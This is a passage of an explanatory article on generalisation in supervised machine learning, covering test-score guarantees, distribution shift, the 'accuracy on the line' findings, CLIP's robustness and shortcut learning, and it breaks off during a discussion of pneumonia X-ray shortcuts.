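# Limits of generalisation and control in supervised machine learning

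## What does a good test score guarantee?

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor from examples whose correct answers people already know. A developer collects inputs, such as photographs, loan applications or passages of text, labels each one, and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule connecting inputs to labels. The developer then scores the rule on further examples that the algorithm did not use. Models with excellent scores can still fail when conditions change, when someone alters an input slightly, or when a user repeats the same request. Their behaviour can also be hard to set or correct.

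### A small classifier

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good. The input is two numbers, colour from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown) and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), and the label is "good" or "bad". Every mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier is any division of the square into a good region and a bad one. One of the simplest classifiers is a straight line with soft brown fruit on one side and hard green fruit on the other.

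To choose between lines the shopper needs a loss, a number for the cost of each prediction. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from some family of classifiers $F$, the one with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

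Here $x_i$ is the colour and softness of one mango, $y_i$ is its label, and $F$ is the set of all straight lines.

Finding the line with the fewest errors is computationally hard, as Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), so most algorithms minimise a smoother substitute for the error rate. The perceptron, which Rosenblatt developed in 1957, takes the mangoes one at a time and uses the sign of a weighted sum of each mango's features as its prediction. It changes the weights only if the sign is wrong, or right by too small a margin, adding the features of a good mango to the weights or subtracting those of a bad one. Each correction moves the line towards the right answer for that mango, but sometimes makes the predictions for others worse. Neural networks have thousands or billions of weights, compared with the line's three,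 but they are also trained in small steps that lower the loss on a few examples.

A model can have a low training error and still fail on new data. A lookup table that stores every mango the shopper has tasted, and labels all others bad, makes no training errors but can't identify a good mango it hasn't stored. Developers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set. Woody Bledsoe may have been the first to do this. Using handwritten characters that Bell Labs had collected from 50 people, he trained on the characters from 40 of them and tested on those from the other 10. The error rate was about 60%.

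### How much the score pins down

A test score is informative about future mangoes only if all the examples, in training, testing and use, are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Sometimes people have to rearrange the data to make it hold. The US standards institute NIST had collected handwritten digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing. The creators of MNIST, the best-known benchmark of handwritten digits, shuffled the two sets together before splitting them again.

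Suppose the mango shopper also has 10,000 test mangoes, and settled on a line before looking at any of them. Let $\mu$ be the line's true error rate under the distribution and $\hat\mu$ its error rate on the $n$ test mangoes. Each test result is an independent draw that equals 1 (wrong) or 0 (right), which is all that Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 requires. *AutoSpec* (2024), a paper on specifications for neural networks, gives it in this form:

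$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.014$$

If the line is right on 9,000 of the 10,000 mangoes, its true accuracy lies between about 88.6% and 91.4%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 test mangoes the margin would be 4.3 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many examples. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights or the shape of the distribution. The inequality is cautious, since at 90% accuracy on 10,000 mangoes the ordinary normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 points rather than 1.4.

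*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) points out, however, that the rule holds for a fixed classifier and does not automatically carry over when the same sample was used both to fit and to evaluate it. Reusing a test set causes a milder form of this problem. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the margin of error for $k$ models chosen independently of the test set grows only like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.3 points for all of them at once. If developers choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is around 30 points for the same numbers. This can happen when someone generates many classifiers that guess at random, keeps those that beat 50% on the test set, and combines them by majority vote. The combined classifier scores well on that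 test set but is no better than chance on new examples.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a method for reusing test data more safely. In practice, ordinary reuse has done less damage than it could in the worst case. When researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scores fell, but the models that did better on the old test generally still did better on the new one.

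### What the guarantee leaves out

Even on a fresh test set, a score is only an average. Suppose that of every 100 mangoes at the stall, 50 are good, 40 are hard and bad, and 10 are mushy and bad, and that the line is right about all of them except the mushy ones, which it classifies as good. Its accuracy is 90%, but a buyer holding a mushy mango cannot learn from that score that the line is wrong about every mushy one. Accuracy also differs between groups in real data. Hardt and Recht's textbook reports that a standard model predicting incomes above $50,000 from 1994 US census data is right about 85% of the time overall, but 91% of the time for people recorded as Black and nearly 93% for women. Almost everyone in those two groups falls below the cut-off, which makes them easy to classify.

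The guarantee also fails for inputs that someone picks with the classifier in mind. A seller who knows where the line is can stain a hard green mango just enough to move it across. Such mangoes may be so rare in ordinary trade that they don't measurably change the error rate, so a classifier with 99% accuracy could be wrong about every one the seller prepares.

A test score also doesn't show why the answers are right. If the good mangoes at one stall all happened to have a red sticker, a classifier that relied on the sticker would pass the test as easily as one that relied on ripeness, but it would fail at a stall without those stickers. Researchers call such cues shortcuts.

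### When the data change

The sticker fails at the next stall because the distribution there is different, and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the distribution that the test set came from. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. A common classification, set out in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), groups shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ has changed.

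In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons. At the mango stall, half the stock might be mushy at the end of the season. Mushy mangoes would be as bad as before, but the line's accuracy would drop from 90% to 50%.

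Label shift is a change in how common each label is, $p(y)$, while the mangoes within each label look the same. If a poor harvest raises the share of bad mangoes from 50% to 80%, the line still classifies every good mango and four in five bad ones correctly, but its accuracy falls to 84%. After a harvest with 90% good fruit, its accuracy would rise to 98%, again with no change in how well it recognises each kind.

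Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of raising the cut-off for a "positive" result, which makes some previously positive inputs negative. The shopper would face concept shift if their family started making green mango salad and wanted hard mangoes instead. If every label flipped, 90% accuracy would become 10%, even though the mangoes would look the same. Detecting or correcting concept shift requires new labels.

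In practice, the three can occur together. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) allows for all of them in its study of 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, because economic cycles and regulation can change both who borrows and who repays.

More training data from the old source does not remove the problem. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bounded the excess loss that a model trained by empirical risk minimisation suffers in a new environment:

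$$\text{excess loss} \le L \cdot d(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}) + C_n$$

The distance $d$ measures how far probability has to move to turn the old distribution into the new one, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change as the data change. $C_n$ contains the sampling error, which shrinks with more examples, but the first term does not depend on the number of examples. Li and colleagues also constructed a case showing that the first term's linear growth with distance cannot be improved in general. The bound is an upper limit, so a particular model may do much better, but we cannot tell from the old test score whether it will.

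### Why large networks generalise at all

Test error is hard to predict from theory even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. The classical explanation of why training error resembles test error works for straight lines, which are so inflexible that few of them can fit a large sample by luck. Vaishnavh Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), gives a standard bound on the gap between the two errors, of order $\sqrt{p/m}$ for $p$ weights and $m$ training examples. With three weights and 10,000 mangoes, the bound is small. For a network with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images, it exceeds 5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

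In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, without the usual devices for preventing overfitting. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network by the same procedure. It again reached 100% on the training images, in only modestly more time, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten categories. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

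The network can therefore memorise the whole training set, and training will make it do so when there is no pattern to learn. The architecture and the algorithm were identical in both runs, so neither alone can explain the good result with true labels. The usual safeguards cannot explain it either, because adding random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

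Ten years later, there has been progress but the question is not settled. Many explanations hold that training tends to find "simple" solutions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems are about simple families of models, while these explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models, which no theorem connects to accuracy on new data. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, derive bounds from the features that a trained network has learned. For fully connected networks, these bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those based on size.

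None of this undermines the test score, because the Hoeffding calculation does not depend on explaining why the network generalises. But as Nagarajan's thesis notes, a held-out test shows only that a network generalises, not why. Without an explanation, there is little basis for predicting what the network will do under untested conditions. The classical bounds do not provide that basis, because they do not address distribution shift or adversarial robustness, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes.

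### Language models

A language model begins as a classifier with a very large set of labels. The input is a stretch of text, the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Since the text already contains the labels, developers can train on enormous collections without paying anyone to annotate them. They usually then fine-tune the model by training it further, with the same loss, on examples of requests with good responses. Up to this point, this is still empirical risk minimisation.

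In reinforcement learning, which normally comes next, the model generates its own answers. Each answer gets a reward, which may come from a program that checks the result or from a second model trained on human preferences. Training then makes answers with high rewards more probable. This stage has no fixed list of correct labels, and the answers available to learn from change as the model changes, so the assumption of one fixed distribution describes it poorly.

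MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. If they were independent draws from the questions that users ask, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee that a model's accuracy on users' questions is within 1.1 points of its test score. But MMLU's questions are exam-style and users ask for many other things, so this guarantee does not apply. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also points out that evaluators do not know what a model saw in training, so a weaker model may have had more practice on material close to the test. The essay suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

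### Prediction and control

Whether an operator can set or correct a model is a separate question from how accurate it is under new conditions, as the mango line shows. A shopper who wants fewer bad purchases can move the line so that fewer mangoes pass, and can work out the effect beforehand, but cannot correct only the mistake about mushy mangoes. Ripe fruit lies between hard fruit and mushy fruit in the square, so any straight line that puts both kinds of bad mango on the same side puts the ripe ones there too, however much data the shopper collects.

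A larger model can represent far more kinds of behaviour, but this raises new problems of control. An operator steers a language model through its instructions or by further training. It is unclear whether any available instruction will produce the desired output (roughly what control theorists call controllability), or whether correcting one behaviour will disturb the rest. A model could predict well in every market in the country and still be hard to adjust, or be easy to adjust and predict badly. A new test set can measure accuracy in a new market, but measuring control requires changing an instruction or a weight and recording everything that changes with it.

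## How much accuracy is lost when the data change?

The smallest measured shift comes from building the same test set twice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind the original, matched the mix of search keywords in each category, and had two graduate students label the images using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the original source, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each category.

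Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain losses of this size, because the margin of error on the new test sets was only about one point.

Recht and colleagues think a small difference between the old and new images is a more likely cause of the lower scores than years of reusing the old test sets. Recent models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, so if reuse were the cause, they should have gained little on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Reuse could still have inflated every model's old score by the same amount.

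"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes three new test sets of correctly labelled photographs drawn from the same pool. The sets differ in their average selection rate, the share of workers shown an image who selected it for its category. When this rate was 73%, close to the original test set's 71%, the models' accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%, the rate for the most frequently selected images. The choice among correctly labelled photographs therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks developed after 2012. In a small test on another dataset, CIFAR-10, average human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images, even for those the models found hardest.

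### Hospitals, cameras and years

The changes are larger when a model is used in a new place or a later year. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts in *WILDS* and trained standard models on each by empirical risk minimisation. Five of their results are in the table below. The F1 score in the second row accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications and is averaged over species.

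| Task | What changes | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in wildlife photos | Camera | F1 score | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Year | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Locating wheat heads in field photos | Place and time | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
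| Completing computer code | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The size of such a loss depends on which results are compared. The wheat model was trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely there, its heads are harder to tell apart, even for a model trained there. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some of the new fields, and tested both models on the same new images. The second model scored 63.3%, so the new fields were not simply too hard. They did the same for the satellite images. For the tumour slides, the 93.2% comes from other slides at the training hospitals, so harder slides at the new hospital could explain part of the 23-point gap.

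Accuracy can also fall sharply without any new source of data. A model that detected toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% of the time on comments mentioning the demographic group for which it did worst. If such comments became more common, the average would fall towards 56.0%. Shifts can also compound, as in the satellite data, where accuracy differed between regions only when the year changed as well.

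These figures don't measure how common such large losses are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which accuracy dropped. They also found real shifts that reduced accuracy only slightly, such as using a model that recognises objects on the road in new locations, or using a model that rates product reviews on new product categories. In records of police stops in New York, a model's accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. The more likely cause of the differences was noisier data for those groups.

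### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy losses range from 3 to 23 points, but Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a regular pattern in many of them. They trained a wide range of models on the same data and tested each one on ordinary held-out examples (in-distribution) and on a shifted test set (out-of-distribution). They then plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical. A model that lost no accuracy would sit on the diagonal. Most sat well below it, and for many shifts the points formed a nearly perfect straight line.

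The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on a second rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, 99.6% among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks. The theory of distribution shift had not predicted this, because the bounds known at the time limited how far the two accuracies could differ but allowed the points to scatter anywhere within that limit.

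The line is straightest after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in ordinary percentages cannot continue indefinitely. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy by the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Writing $\Phi^{-1}$ for this conversion, the line is

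$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}}) + v$$

In the CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues, accuracy on the new images fell from 98.4% to 95.5% for the best model, from 93.5% to 85.2% for a mid-ranking network, and from 85.6% to 73.1% for a method that predates modern networks. The losses are 2.9, 8.3 and 12.5 percentage points, but on the probit scale they are nearly equal, at 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45.

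Recht and colleagues also offered a simple account of how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty $\tau$ and every model a skill $s$, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

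$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy equals the fraction, which rises linearly with skill. This is true for both test sets, so plotting one accuracy against the other on this scale also gives a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then $u = 1$ and every model drops by the same amount, much as in the CIFAR-10 figures. Recht and colleagues present this account as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a single number can describe everything that matters about a model.

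Miller and colleagues proved a related result for linear classifiers on bell-shaped data. The points lie close to a line when there are many input features and the direction of the shift does not depend on the particular classifier. A mango seller who chooses how to stain fruit based on the classifier violates the second condition.

Miller and colleagues also varied the settings, the length of training and the amount of data, from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. All of these changes moved models along the same line. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on the shifted test only as much as the higher score on the ordinary test would predict.

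### Height above the line

A model that did better than its ordinary score predicts would sit above the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the height above it effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}}(f))$$

Here $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new test that the line predicts from accuracy on the old test. Two imaginary models illustrate the problem. Model A scores 80% on the old test and 75% on the new one, and model B scores 90% on the old test and 76% on the new one.

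For the rebuilt ImageNet, the line in ordinary percentages is roughly $\beta(x) = 1.11x - 20.2$. It predicts 68.6% for model A, which therefore has an effective robustness of +6.4 points. It predicts 79.7% for model B if we extend it slightly beyond the best models of 2019, so model B has an effective robustness of −3.7 points. Model B is still the better choice for someone who needs a classifier today, since it is more accurate on both tests. Effective robustness shows whether a way of building models improves accuracy on the new test by more than accuracy on the original test would predict.

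Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used techniques meant to improve robustness, and most of these techniques gave no benefit on unedited photographs from new sources. (A separate section covers later methods of training for shift.) A high $\rho$ can also be misleading. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images were 6.7 points above the line on one set of video frames, but those with a common design called ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, typically by one or two points, but not always. One network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

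### Does CLIP rise above it?

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP seemed to be a much larger exception. It learns from images and captions collected from the web. To classify a picture, it compares it with a written description of each category and picks the closest match, so it can take the ImageNet test without training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that this approach removed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions. The paper's reasoning was that a model never trained on ImageNet could not have learned cues that work only there.

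*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports on models trained by CLIP's method on ImageNet pictures with captions. At a given accuracy on the original test, these models had roughly the same accuracy on changed data as ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, so the captions alone did not explain CLIP's advantage.

The remaining possible explanation was the web images, which might have included the test pictures or very similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in a test set of sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every web image that resembled a test picture more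 closely than anything in ImageNet did, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close resemblance explains only a small part of the result.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned how effective robustness is compared between models trained on different data. The measure assumes that the horizontal axis shows in-distribution accuracy, but ImageNet is not in-distribution for a model trained on the web. Models trained on YFCC, a web collection, had higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models when ImageNet was on that axis, but lower when the axis used a test set drawn from YFCC. A model scores lower on an unfamiliar reference test, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the shifted data, so the model appears to exceed the prediction.

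They solved this by predicting accuracy on the shifted data from both reference tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane. For models trained on a sample of LAION, average effective robustness was 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference and 0.00 with both. For models that others had trained on LAION, it fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. The plane also fitted much better. On a test set of artistic renditions, it accounted for 98% of the variation between models, compared with 22% for the line.

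CLIP's high accuracy on sketches and artwork is useful to people with such pictures, whatever explains it. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that this accuracy is about what one should expect from a model that is good at web images in general, and that CLIP has no special ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of images. Their method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it is hard to apply when developers keep that data private. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP beat standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the other kinds of shift in the benchmark.

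### Where the line breaks down

Accuracy on the tumour slides does not follow the line. Miller and colleagues found that models about 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after they averaged ten training runs of each model.

The line also fits poorly for some artificial shifts. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern across pixels as the images, it explained 93%.

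Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, and deliberately made some of the training labels wrong. In the shifted test set, colour was less strongly linked to the label. With few wrong labels, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the shifted test, but with many wrong labels they did worse. The same reversal appeared in more than 400 models trained on satellite images, where the region partly predicted the label and the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The reversal appeared only when the models had fitted every wrong label. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the shifted data.

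In the mango example, suppose a few good mangoes are labelled "bad" by mistake. Colour and softness cannot explain these labels, so a model that fits them must use irrelevant details, such as scratches, stem length or position in the crate, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Each has a small weight and does little harm at the first stall. But if many of them change at the next stall in a direction that works against the weights, their combined effect can outweigh colour and softness.

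The paper's theorem for linear classifiers describes this case. Under conditions on the weights, the direction of the shift and how narrowly the classifier gets its answers right, the probability that the shift turns a correct answer into a wrong one is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ grows with the number of nuisance features in use. Extra data can increase the loss of accuracy, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors a larger dataset contains more mistakes to memorise. However, corrupting labels with probability 0.5 is extreme, and the usual relation held at low noise.

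A good result on one shifted test set is also weak evidence about another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) took two families of language models, OPT (2022) and OLMo2 (2024), and fine-tuned each model on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% in distribution and 86.0% on one of the shifted sets, but 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. Guessing would give 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored higher than OPT on PAWS (69.6%) but lower on a set of science questions (60.7%, compared with OPT's 76.8%).

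Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether a model tends to do better than expected on one test set when it does better than expected on another. At several points during fine-tuning, they subtracted the accuracy predicted by the in-distribution score from the actual accuracy on each test set, and correlated the differences between pairs of sets. They found no consistent pattern, and the same two sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another. The study covers a single task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

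LIBERO is a popular benchmark of tabletop robot tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, on which many systems now score close to 100%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports tests of 17 robot-control models in familiar and altered conditions. In the familiar setting, the models succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Changes made before the robot started, such as a different camera position, lowered their success rates by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points. Changes during the task, such as moving the target object, lowered them by 16.7 to 32.5 points.

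Scores in the familiar setting partly predicted scores when conditions changed during the task. The two weakest models remained the weakest, and the best remained the best. But among the twelve models that scored above 90% in the familiar setting, success under these changes ranged from 61.0% to 81.8%, and a higher familiar score did not reliably mean a higher score under the changes. For example, FastWAM fell from 97.8% to 70.1%, while π0.5 fell from 93.3% to 73.8%. Some high-scoring models had evidently not learned the task as people would describe it. They made the same grasping movement after researchers removed the target object, and moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was a string of meaningless words.

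### Using a score to forecast

When two models are trained on the same data, the one that is clearly more accurate in distribution is usually also more accurate under a natural shift. A difference of one or two percentage points between leading models is much weaker evidence. If the models were trained on different data, the comparison depends on which reference test is used.

To predict a model's loss of accuracy from its ordinary score, we need results from other models already tested under the same shift. A hospital group that has tested twenty models at a new site could plot each model's accuracy there against its ordinary score. If the points form a line, the group could use it to predict how a twenty-first model will perform at the site. Without the earlier results, the group wouldn't know where the line is or whether there is one.

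A small labelled sample from the new site is often more useful than a better score from the old one. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 independently drawn examples are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 14 percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to rank good models, but narrow enough to distinguish a tumour detector that still works at the new hospital from one that does no better than chance.

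## Why do models learn cues that later fail?

Many of these losses occur because the model relies on a shortcut, like the red sticker on the good mangoes. This can happen even when training works as intended. Suppose a developer wants a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and two cues are available. The background, water or land, matches the bird in 95% of the images. The bird's shape, to the extent that a model can detect it, gives the right answer in 90%.

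A rule based on the background has a training error of 5% and a rule based on shape has one of 10%, so empirical risk minimisation picks the background. Using both cues does not help. If the two make their mistakes independently, 1,000 training images divide up like this:

| | Shape right | Shape wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Background right** | 855 | 95 |
| **Background wrong** | 45 | 5 |

The two cues conflict in 140 images, and the background indicates the correct label in 95 of them. The most accurate rule with access to both cues therefore always follows the background.

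Suppose that in a new place the background matches the bird only 50% of the time. The background rule scores 50% there, and the shape rule still scores 90%. The background rule is wrong about every duck on grass and every sparrow by a pond. It was wrong about all of them in the training data too, so its worst-group accuracy was already 0%, but these images made up only 5% of that data.

Sagawa and colleagues built a real dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, in 2019, and researchers still use it to study shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) maps the image regions that classifiers relied on in Waterbirds and four other datasets. It reports several distinct shortcut patterns within a single dataset, so a developer who removes one cue may leave others in place.

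### A preference for simple cues

The background was the more accurate cue in the training images, but neural networks can also settle on a simple cue when a better one is available, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by building datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. If all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative examples on the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

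One dataset had 50 features, one simple and 49 five-band, and any of them alone could predict the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the simple one. In a version with pictures, each image showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck. After the digits were shuffled among the test images, the network did no better than guessing. Shuffling the vehicles instead did not change its results, so it had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks.

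Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy while the banded features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature, and this lowered their accuracy even on data from the same distribution as the training data.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjectured that their findings extend to ordinary data. Showing this is difficult partly because there is no agreed definition of a "feature" in a photograph. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines simplicity bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

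### How the simple cue wins

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof that follows this process through training. The inputs are lists of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they are the same, a rule known as XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither value alone predicts the label, so a network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of the examples. The other values are noise. XOR is always right, so the shortcut is less accurate even on the training data.

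The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. All weights start small and random, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them slightly after each batch of new examples.

The shortcut weights first line up with the output weights, which takes very few steps. A neuron with a positive output weight pushes the answer towards "positive", so the loss falls if it responds to a third value of +1, while a neuron with a negative output weight comes to respond to −1.

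The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, because each step increases them in proportion to their current size. The weights for the XOR pattern grow in the same way, but their initial push is about $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller, or 100 times smaller for an input with $d = 10{,}000$ values. The XOR pattern affects a neuron's training only when the first two values determine whether the neuron is active, which is rare among so many noisy inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's output follows the third value on nearly every example.

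The final phase takes up most of the training. The loss that LaBonte and Muthukumar use gives little weight to examples that the network already gets right with a wide margin, which now include nearly all the examples on which the shortcut works. These examples could have taught the network XOR, but they now hardly change its weights. The exceptions still have an effect, but there are too few of them to teach it XOR. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut matches the label and 0% where it doesn't, even after the network has seen as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

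The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept it fixed and large enough in simulations with 100 inputs, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and some neurons went on to learn XOR while others kept the shortcut. For a simplified network with a single neuron, they derived the rate at which the XOR weights grow once the shortcut has settled:

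$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 if 5% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 if 1% do, so the model learns the better rule about three times more slowly when exceptions are rarer. A developer who stops training when the average score levels off may stop before the model has learned that rule.

### Shortcuts in X-rays and photographs

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the effect can be in medical data, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana, so anything that reveals the hospital system helps to predict the disease. A network trained to identify the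 hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It could use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital system.

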